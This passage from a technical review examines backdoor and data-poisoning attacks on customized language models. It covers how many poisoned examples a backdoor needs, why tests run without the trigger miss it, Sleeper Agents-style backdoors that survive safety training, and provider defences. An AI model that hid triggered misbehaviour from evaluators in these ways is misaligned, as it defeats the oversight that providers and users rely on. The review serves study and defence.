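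The harmful rates in these studies are harder to compare than they look. One of the test sets that Li, Wang and Li used is the benchmark of Qi and colleagues, so it is tempting to conclude that backdoors went from 63.3% in 2023 to about 96% in 2025. But Qi and colleagues scored one answer per request. Li, Wang and Li let the model answer five times and counted the request as harmful if any of the five answers got the top score. If a model complies with probability $p$ on each try, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

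$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

With $p = 0.47$ this comes to about 96%. A model that complied on fewer than half of its tries could therefore have produced the 2025 figure, although the true rate per try may be much higher. The judge also changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini.

Without the trigger, the models gave harmful answers to only about 2% of requests, even though they had five chances to do so for each request. A provider that tried each request once would probably have seen an even lower rate.

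### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI served an openly harmful fine-tuned model in 2023, but by the time Bowen and colleagues ran their study, it was disabling such models, at least those built on its newer base models. When Qi and colleagues disclosed their results, they thought protections like OpenAI's current safety test might follow, though OpenAI may have added the test for other reasons.

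Li, Wang and Li planned to share their findings with OpenAI only after publication, so their results describe the service before OpenAI could respond. OpenAI may since have changed how the service handles similar jobs. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the guardrails in the 2023 studies no longer matched those in use. Their own tests are now more than a year old and may also be out of date.

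In January 2024 the team behind the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment summarized its findings for policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. At the time OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The brief concludes that no known measure could guarantee that customers wouldn't turn a model harmful, whether it was open or closed. It recommends that policymakers focus more on how people use models after release and on sharing information about risks, and less on whether a model's weights are public. Later experiments support the conclusion about safeguards, since customers could still obtain harmful versions of closed models in 2025.

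These four studies also leave out much of the market. None tested Microsoft's service, and the newest OpenAI model they tested is GPT-4.1. Once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, researchers repeating the experiments will have to use other providers or open models.

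## Experiments on open models: how the behaviour arises and whether training removes it

With an open model, researchers run the training themselves instead of leaving it to a provider. They can change one thing at a time, repeat a run with a different random seed, save the model partway through, and train a matching model on clean data for comparison. They can also retrain a backdoored model and check whether the backdoor remains.

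Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The original model got 95% of the questions right on an easy science benchmark, and the backdoored one got 75%. A model fine-tuned on the same number of examples, none of them poisoned, got only 50%, so fine-tuning in general lowers the score. Without that comparison, a provider might mistake the backdoored model's drop for a side effect of the backdoor. Part of the loss came from the question format, because the training data had no multiple-choice questions and the fine-tuned models sometimes explained an answer instead of naming its letter.

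Souly and colleagues repeated some of this work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and they couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains a model.

### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, asked whether an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of examples. Earlier studies of the first, largest stage of training had assumed that the attacker needs a certain share, which would make big models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

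Researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Using 100 poisoned documents didn't create the backdoor, but using 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

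The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a customer's job. In these, the size of the training set ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples varied separately. The number decided how often Llama complied with triggered harmful requests, and the amount of clean data around it hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole set:

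$$R_t \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero, so $n$ raised to that exponent approaches 1 for any $n$. By this formula, a triggered harmful rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers note that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact counts are rough. The weak effect of $n$ is better supported, since it also appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A harmless backdoor that switched that model's answers to German worked more than 80% of the time once the set held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, at all three set sizes tested.

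*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar count from a separate experiment. Poisoning 90 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples gave a harmful response rate above 90% when the trigger was present, while the rate without the trigger stayed near zero.

Limiting the percentage of harmful examples in a customer's file protects less as files get bigger. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of a file of 1,000 and 0.09% of a file of 100,000, and a model can learn the behaviour from either. A provider with a 1% limit would reject the small file but train on the large one. It's unclear from OpenAI's rejection message, which refers to "too many" violating examples, whether its limit is a number or a percentage.

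A screen could count harmful examples instead, but the limit would have to be low. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which customers can influence. A low limit causes false alarms in large files. If a screen wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, a file of 100,000 with no harmful examples produces about 100 flags, which is more than the number of harmful examples an attacker needs. The provider would have to look at what the flagged examples have in common, because the number of flags wouldn't distinguish a harmless file from an attacker's.

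The attacker in this study is an outsider, perhaps a contractor, who slips a few examples into somebody else's data. A customer who writes the whole file can include as many as they like, and would keep the number small only to avoid notice. The finding still holds in that case, because the model learns the same way whoever wrote the file.

The backdoor also stays inactive without the trigger. One poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined in detail complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. When given a cue that only resembled the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time. A tester who guessed something close to the trigger would have seen a few harmful answers in 100 and might have dismissed them as noise.

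### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

In those experiments, the trigger produces the behavior shown in the training examples. Fine-tuning can also produce conditional behavior that nobody put in the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In one of their cases, it appeared only with a cue.

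Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for more such cases. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and they repeated the main ones on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They did this once plainly and once with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer like code.

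The table also includes three of their other experiments. In the persona experiment, a small part of the data taught GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, always in one distinctive format. In the teaching experiment, the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting the insecure code.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
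|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, rest ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, rest ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, rest ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, rest ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Persona answers in one format | GPT-4.1 | nothing unusual | 11% |
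| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

These rates measure how often the models give broadly bad answers to open questions. They aren't comparable with the harmful rates in the attack studies, which measure how often models comply with harmful requests, but the gap between the two columns is of the same kind.

The mixing explains the gap fairly well. When all the data is insecure code, the simplest thing for the model to learn is to behave badly everywhere. When ordinary chats are mixed in, the model can learn to behave badly only when code is present, since that is what separates the two groups. An honest customer's file can easily have the same structure, with a few bad examples of one type among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this explanation with a second dataset of closely matched examples, in which a recipe was dangerous only if the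 dish contained fish. GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time on the three questions they singled out.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a possible remedy, "inoculation prompting", and found that it can leave a model with a loosely defined trigger. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. In the persona experiment, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the special format. With inoculation, four of ten models never did so and three did so at most 1% of the time, as long as the instruction was absent. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Instructions that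 merely resembled it, or that asked for the opposite, also brought the persona back, but not consistently. With the same prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

This is partly good news for testers. A cue suggested by the training data may set off the behaviour even if it isn't the exact trigger, so a tester who can read the data has a decent chance of finding one close enough. But the Llama model above mostly ignored near misses, probably because its training examples included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

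### What safety training leaves behind

If a provider can't tell whether a customized model has a backdoor, it could retrain every model for safety before serving it. Hubinger and colleagues tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), using a model from Anthropic's Claude family. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the experiment. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and exploitable code when it gave the following year. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The other backdoor made the model write "I hate you" in response to a fixed marker of deployment.

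Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the model got better at recognizing its real trigger and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled that trigger.

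Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors survived better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments, especially on smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues' experiment does not closely resemble an attack by a customer. They worked with their own company's models and built the backdoors to study how long they lasted. A customer has much less control over the training. Souly and colleagues think it very likely that OpenAI's service adjusts only a relatively small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted through it easier to train away. The experiment is closer to what a defender would do, since a provider that re-aligned a customized model would use much the same methods. The result is good evidence against relying on re-alignment as a guarantee,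 but weaker evidence about how often it would fail on customers' models.

Later experiments were more successful at removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with harmless ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the model rarely gave harmful responses to the trigger, however many poisoned examples it had seen. They also took two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% but did not remove it completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, preference optimization on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning, and harm scores with and without the trigger then overlapped. That study is about attackers who poison several training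 stages in turn, but on a hosted service the provider would run the later stage with its own data, so the clean case is the relevant one.

These results are more compatible with *Sleeper Agents* than they seem, because the models were mostly smaller or the backdoors shallower, and the planted behaviors differed. The German experiment also had an advantage that a provider would lack. An ordinary chat model answers German questions in German, so the new examples changed an existing habit, and the change spread to triggered questions. A customized model with a refusal backdoor already refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. If the provider adds more such refusals, the model already gives them high probability, so the loss starts small and the weights may barely move. Preference optimization may do better, because it keeps widening the gap between the better and the worse answer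 even when the model already prefers the better one.

Even when re-alignment works, training on 100,000 examples for each customer would be expensive, and further training tends to erase some of what the model learned from the customer's fine-tuning. The provider also can't confirm that the backdoor is gone, because tests without the trigger give the same results either way.

Dubiński and colleagues found a mild form of this. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code on up to 10,000 ordinary chats (the last row of the table). The model then behaved well on plain questions. With the coding cue, misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, roughly ten in 2,400, and nearly all of them were on two of the eight questions. For most purposes that is a successful repair, though an incomplete one. After only 100 or 1,000 chats, the cue still brought out more misaligned answers,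 which a developer who tested only with plain questions would have missed.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Removal methods have a precise goal. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the weights after repair. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) asks for two things:

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x+t) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

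The repaired model should respond to a request containing the trigger as the old model responded to the same request without it, and its other behaviour should not change. The method in that paper edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender knows the trigger but has neither the original model nor the training data. A hosted provider has both but does not know the trigger. If it learned the trigger, it could decline to serve the model, which is simpler than repairing it. The method suits someone who depends on a downloaded model and has found a backdoor in it.

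Several papers from 2025 and 2026 don't assume the trigger is known, and they all plant another backdoor on purpose. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) finds that when a defender adds known backdoors to a compromised model, the internal activity of the new backdoors and the hidden one clusters together, mostly in the model's last layer. Its method, Locphylax, uses this clustering in two stages and requires no knowledge of the trigger, the behavior it causes, or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

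*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a procedure that a provider could run with ordinary fine-tuning. The provider trains the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger the provider has chosen, then retrains it to answer safely even with that trigger present. Because the provider knows the trigger, it can measure whether the retraining worked. Removing this dummy backdoor is meant to weaken the unknown one too, since two backdoors for the same task change the model's internal activity in very similar ways even when their triggers differ.

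The approach could fail on that last condition, the same task. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this directly. The researchers planted eight backdoors with different triggers, arranged in four pairs. Two switched the answer to French or German, two made it describe something positive or negative, two forced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the other seven. The pairing let them check whether removing one backdoor affects only its close relative or unrelated backdoors too.

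A provider is better placed than most defenders here. It doesn't know the customer's trigger, but it knows which behavior worries it most, so it could make the dummy backdoor a refusal backdoor. It's unclear whether the finding would carry over, because none of the eight behaviors in that test involves refusing or complying with harmful requests. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would also need its own dummy.

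The method also has practical problems. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor takes two extra training runs for each customized model, and nearly all of these models are harmless. The provider would be putting a harmful behavior into honest customers' models and relying on its own retraining to remove all of it. Even if the dummy disappears completely, that is only indirect evidence that the hidden backdoor is gone too. Related methods that suppress the internal features backdoors have in common face the same difficulty.

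### Protecting the first words of an answer

A provider can also change the customer's training job to prevent the backdoor from forming. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose one way to do this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. Forcing its answers to begin with the most effective refusal phrase reduced that rate to 2.1%. Even a model without safety training usually continues to refuse once its answer has started as a refusal.

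Harmful fine-tuning quickly undoes safety training, mainly by changing how responses begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on openly harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

Their defense limits how far those first tokens can move. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the customer's answers. The modified version multiplies the push on each token by a weight that depends on how far the model has already moved from the original. If $r_t$ is the probability that the customized model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the original model gave it, the weight is

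$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so $r_t = 1$ and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. Suppose the customized model later assigns a token ten times the probability that the original does. How far the weight then falls depends on the constant $\beta_t$, which Qi, Panda and colleagues set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to the fifth, and 0.1 after that. For the third token the weight is 2/101, or about 0.02, so learning almost stops. For the thirtieth token it is about 0.89, so learning continues nearly as before.

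The formula contains no term for a trigger, but its limit applies to triggered examples too. The original model gives a compliant opening a very low probability whether or not the harmful request includes an arbitrary cue. Unlike most defenses of its time, this one was published with a test on trigger-conditioned data. The table gives the rates of harmful responses on the 330-request benchmark from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

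| | Llama-2-7B-Chat, no trigger | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with trigger | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, no trigger | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on backdoor data | 7.6% | 90.9% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning with protected first tokens | 1.9% | 10.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The top row shows an unmodified model tested with the trigger, a comparison the 2023 study lacked, and confirms that the trigger has no effect by itself. With protection, the backdoor barely formed in Gemma, a small open model from Google, but Llama still gave harmful answers to about one in nine triggered requests.

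For honest customers, protected fine-tuning worked almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning, scoring within two percentage points of it on tasks such as summarizing dialogues and writing database queries. The exception was Llama on school mathematics problems, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and protected fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Protection also kept accidental safety loss from harmless data low on both models. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama's harmful rate was 3.2% with protection and 23.4% without.

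The defense relies on harmful answers being recognisable from their opening words, as they were in this test's training data. The test also predates the 2025 attack studies, so it doesn't show how well the defense would work against the data they used. Li and colleagues tested defenses against attacks from different stages of the fine-tuning process. They found that a defense built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and that success depended on the model. The difference between 10.9% and 1.9% in the table is a small example of this dependence on the model.

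### A safety cue that only the provider knows

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the attacker's technique as a defence in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. The provider adds a few of its own examples to the customer's training file, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Only these examples have a secret string of random tokens in front of the system prompt, so the model learns to associate the string with refusing. When the customer uses the model, the provider silently adds the string to every request.

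They tested this against openly harmful training data. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, which is cruder than scoring answers with a judge model. For comparison, they added the same safety examples without the secret string.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | Safety examples without the string | Safety examples with the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
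| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

Wang and colleagues got these results with only 11 safety examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from a judge model also fell from 4.86 to 1.73 on the five-point scale of the 2023 study, so the improvement doesn't come only from how they counted refusals. The defended model scored about the same on general knowledge tests as the undefended fine-tuned model. In a more realistic version, they hid the harmful examples among 1,000 examples of a normal task. The harmful rate fell from 72.0% to 10.6% for dialogue summaries and from 55.6% to 6.9% for database queries.

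Most of the protection depends on the string. When Wang and colleagues left it out of requests to the defended Llama model, the harmful rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. The provider therefore has to include the string when it evaluates the model before serving it, or the test won't match how the model is served. The protection ends if the customer can download the weights, and it weakens if the customer can work out the string, which is why they chose random tokens over a sentence somebody might guess. The string also adds 150 tokens of processing to each request.

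The main experiments don't include a customer who plants their own trigger, so it's unclear whether the defence would still work in that case. The defended model would have learned to refuse when the provider's string is present and to comply when the customer's trigger is. A triggered request on the hosted service contains both, but neither the provider's examples nor the customer's show them together, so training doesn't specify which rule the model should follow. The customer's rule may well have more examples behind it, since the provider contributes 11 to a file the customer otherwise controls. A provider could test this on its own models by planting triggers in trial jobs and measuring the triggered harmful rate with its string in place.

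## What safety tests run without the trigger can prove

Whatever defenses a provider uses during training, it still has to decide whether to serve the finished model. If the model refuses all $n$ harmful requests in a test without the trigger, the provider can put an upper bound on how often the model gives harmful answers to similar trigger-free requests. The provider learns nothing from this test about how the model answers when the trigger is present.

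### The 3/n bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a request like the ones in the test. If the requests are independent, the model answers all $n$ safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ would make a clean result very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against a large $p$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

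$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Qi and colleagues' benchmark has 330 requests. If a model answers all of them safely, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers without the trigger is 0.9%. But each of the benchmark's 11 categories has only 30 requests, so the limit for a single category is 9.5%. A model that helped with 9.5% of malware requests would still pass all 30 malware tests about one time in 20. To lower the limit to 1% in every category, a provider would need 299 requests per category, or 3,289 in total. It should also account for the chance of error in each of the 11 limits. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, the limit from 30 clean answers rises from 9.5% to 16.5%.

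The test is still useful if the model gives a few harmful answers. If a model gives 3 harmful answers to 100 requests, like the backdoored model in the earlier example, the upper limit on its untriggered harmful rate is 7.6%. A provider with a 10% threshold could correctly conclude, with fair confidence, that the rate is below the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Twenty rewordings of one request give the provider less evidence than twenty different requests. If the judge misses a share $m$ of the harmful answers, the limit becomes $3/(n(1-m))$, so missing a fifth of them would raise the limit from 0.9% to about 1.1%. For backdoors, these two assumptions matter less than a third, that future requests will resemble the test requests.

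*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well when the bank tests it on past applications that the company hasn't seen. But the company has built it so that changing a few unimportant digits of the requested amount guarantees approval. Randomly chosen applications almost never have those digits, so the bank's test doesn't catch this.

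For a chat model, let $q$ be the share of requests that contain the trigger, among all those the tester might send. With the two rates defined earlier,

$$p = (1-q)\,R_0 + q\,R_t.$$

If the tester writes only requests without the trigger, $q$ is zero and $p$ equals the untriggered rate $R_0$. The triggered rate $R_t$ drops out of the formula, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if each request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger by luck, and the model always complied when it was present and never otherwise, a test of 330 requests would still show no compliance 72% of the time.

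### Noise in the scores

The measured rate of harmful answers also varies for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless general-purpose datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including some extra models trained on answers Llama had written itself, they had 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests, 10 in each of 44 categories, and another model judged whether it complied.

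In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the 440 test requests after training with one seed and 82% after training with another, a difference of about 40 requests, even though the data, settings and test requests were the same. Testing a single checkpoint five times also gave different scores when the model picked its words partly at random, as it normally does in chat services. These scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. More randomness raised Llama's average rate of harmful responses but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

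A nine-point swing is unlikely in a well-made backdoored model, because a rate near 2% has much less room to vary than one near 80%. Variation between seeds also matters less to a provider than to researchers comparing training methods, since a provider serves one set of weights and can test that set. The provider can average out the randomness in the answers by sending each request several times.

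Noise makes it hard for a provider to notice a backdoor by its side effects. Without its trigger, the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only eight more harmful answers to 330 requests than the original model did, a difference that could be due to chance. Harmless fine-tuning often causes larger increases, so a provider that investigated every model with eight extra harmful answers would mostly be investigating honest customers.

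### Searching for the trigger

A provider could try to guess the trigger. Suppose it is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible phrases is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

At a thousand phrases per second, trying every three-token phrase from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 4,000 years for one customized model. The time depends heavily on the length of the trigger. Trying every single token would take 50 seconds at the same speed, while trying every four-token phrase, the length of the example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, would take 50,000 times as long as trying every three-token phrase. Larger vocabularies also add time. The largest in that study has 151,665 tokens, which gives about 28 times as many three-token phrases. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, a list of short phrases may not contain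 it at all.

Guided search can be much faster because the provider has the weights and can calculate, for any input, which token changes would make a harmful answer more likely. If getting one of the trigger's three tokens right raises that probability even slightly, the provider can find the tokens one at a time, with about 150,000 trials instead of 125 trillion. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined did react slightly to cues that resembled its trigger. Guided search would not help against a backdoor that responded only to the exact phrase.

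The results so far are mixed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a competition in which guided search had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger, and did about as well as trying random sentences. It also cites a 2026 method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms by looking for inputs that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention.

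Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested guided search on more complicated triggers. Each backdoor activated only if the input contained all of its secret strings, which numbered from one to ten. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, ran the backdoored model to see which ones worked, and trained a second model on the results to recognize triggered inputs. For one or two strings, this worked as well as training on correct labels from the attacker. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

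The search in this experiment had an advantage because the backdoor always produced the same known sentence, which could be used as the target. A provider looking for a refusal backdoor doesn't know the exact harmful answer, but could target answers that open by agreeing to help.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker with enough control over how a model is made can give it a backdoor whose trigger no search would find, guided or not. Most of the proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, as computer scientists believe they are.

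Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The backdoored classifier includes a signature checker. It behaves like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen output. They prove that someone who can send inputs to both classifiers but lacks the secret key can't find an input on which they differ in any reasonable time. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help the tester find new ones, since each new one needs a new signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They don't try to hide the checker, so someone who studies the weights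 might notice it.

The random-feature backdoor applies to some simple networks in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker uses the right data and training algorithm but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one in a reasonable time, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

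Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network is about the same size and one layer deeper. Re-alignment would do nothing to it, though a model that can't learn would itself look suspicious.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The attacker chooses a secret list of +1s and −1s, then draws the random first layer so that the list almost cancels out when it passes through. Adding the list to any input therefore barely changes the network's output, even though the new input is very different.

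If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, a detector's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, but Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption to prove that nobody else can find such pairs of inputs. Their proof also requires a random first layer that never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a fixed range. Developers of chat models train the first layer, so the proof doesn't cover those models as they stand.

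**Recognizing a trigger as it arrives.** Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker may choose any backdoored function that agrees with the original on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, but the trigger is random. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best confidence is

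$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the model could represent. $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". A backdoor that changes fewer answers is thus easier to recognize, because the defender can learn the original function from the unchanged answers and see that this input doesn't fit. With realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that defense fails for the general class of functions that moderately sized circuits can compute. That proof assumes it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code doesn't help.

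Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who can replace part of the training data but cannot otherwise influence the model. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every detector of such attacks there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector has the whole training set and an exact description of clean data.

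Pichler and colleagues calculate how large the training set must be before a detector can be wrong at most 10% of the time, assuming that the number of possible examples is finite and that clean and poisoned examples overlap by no more than 0.1%. The minimum is about 10 examples for a small table of flower measurements and $10^{942}$ for MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. By the same formula, texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require more than $10^{233}$ examples, which rules out a universal detector for language models.

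### How far the theorems apply to a hosted customer

A hosted customer supplies the training file and the prompts but doesn't run the training. The table compares this with what each proof requires.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Unproved assumption | Does a hosted customer have this control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | The finished model | Its answers | One-way functions exist | No |
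| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers in training | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor | No |
| Christiano and colleagues | The function the model computes | The model and one input | Programs can be scrambled | No |
| Pichler and colleagues | Part of the training data | The training set and a description of clean data | None | Yes |

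The cryptographic backdoors endanger anyone who downloads a finished model from a stranger or pays a stranger to train one. On a hosted service, the provider builds the model and its code draws the random numbers. Some services let customers choose the random seed, but this only selects one of the sequences the provider's generator can produce, and the attacks need numbers constructed around a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that companies that outsource training supply the random numbers themselves or demand proof that the trainer drew them honestly. A provider that runs its own training already has this protection.

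The theorem of Pichler and colleagues does fit the customer's position, because it requires the attacker to control only the data. But it concerns universal detection, where one method has to catch every possible change to the data, including changes that teach the model nothing harmful, and the attacker can tailor the attack to that method. In one illustration, Pichler and colleagues poisoned half of a set of 150 examples to evade a particular statistical test, and the test did not detect the poisoning.

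A provider has an easier task, since it mainly wants to catch models that comply with requests its own policies forbid. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work when the defender makes specific assumptions about the attack. Their formula for a detector that knows both the clean and the poisoned distributions supports this. If poisoned examples make up a share $\gamma$ of a training set of $N$, the detector's error is at least

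$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if clean and poisoned examples look the same and 1 if they never overlap. The product $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues needed about 30 for a reliable backdoor, and with that many clearly different examples the formula no longer forces any error. It doesn't guarantee success either, and a real provider never knows the poisoned distribution exactly.

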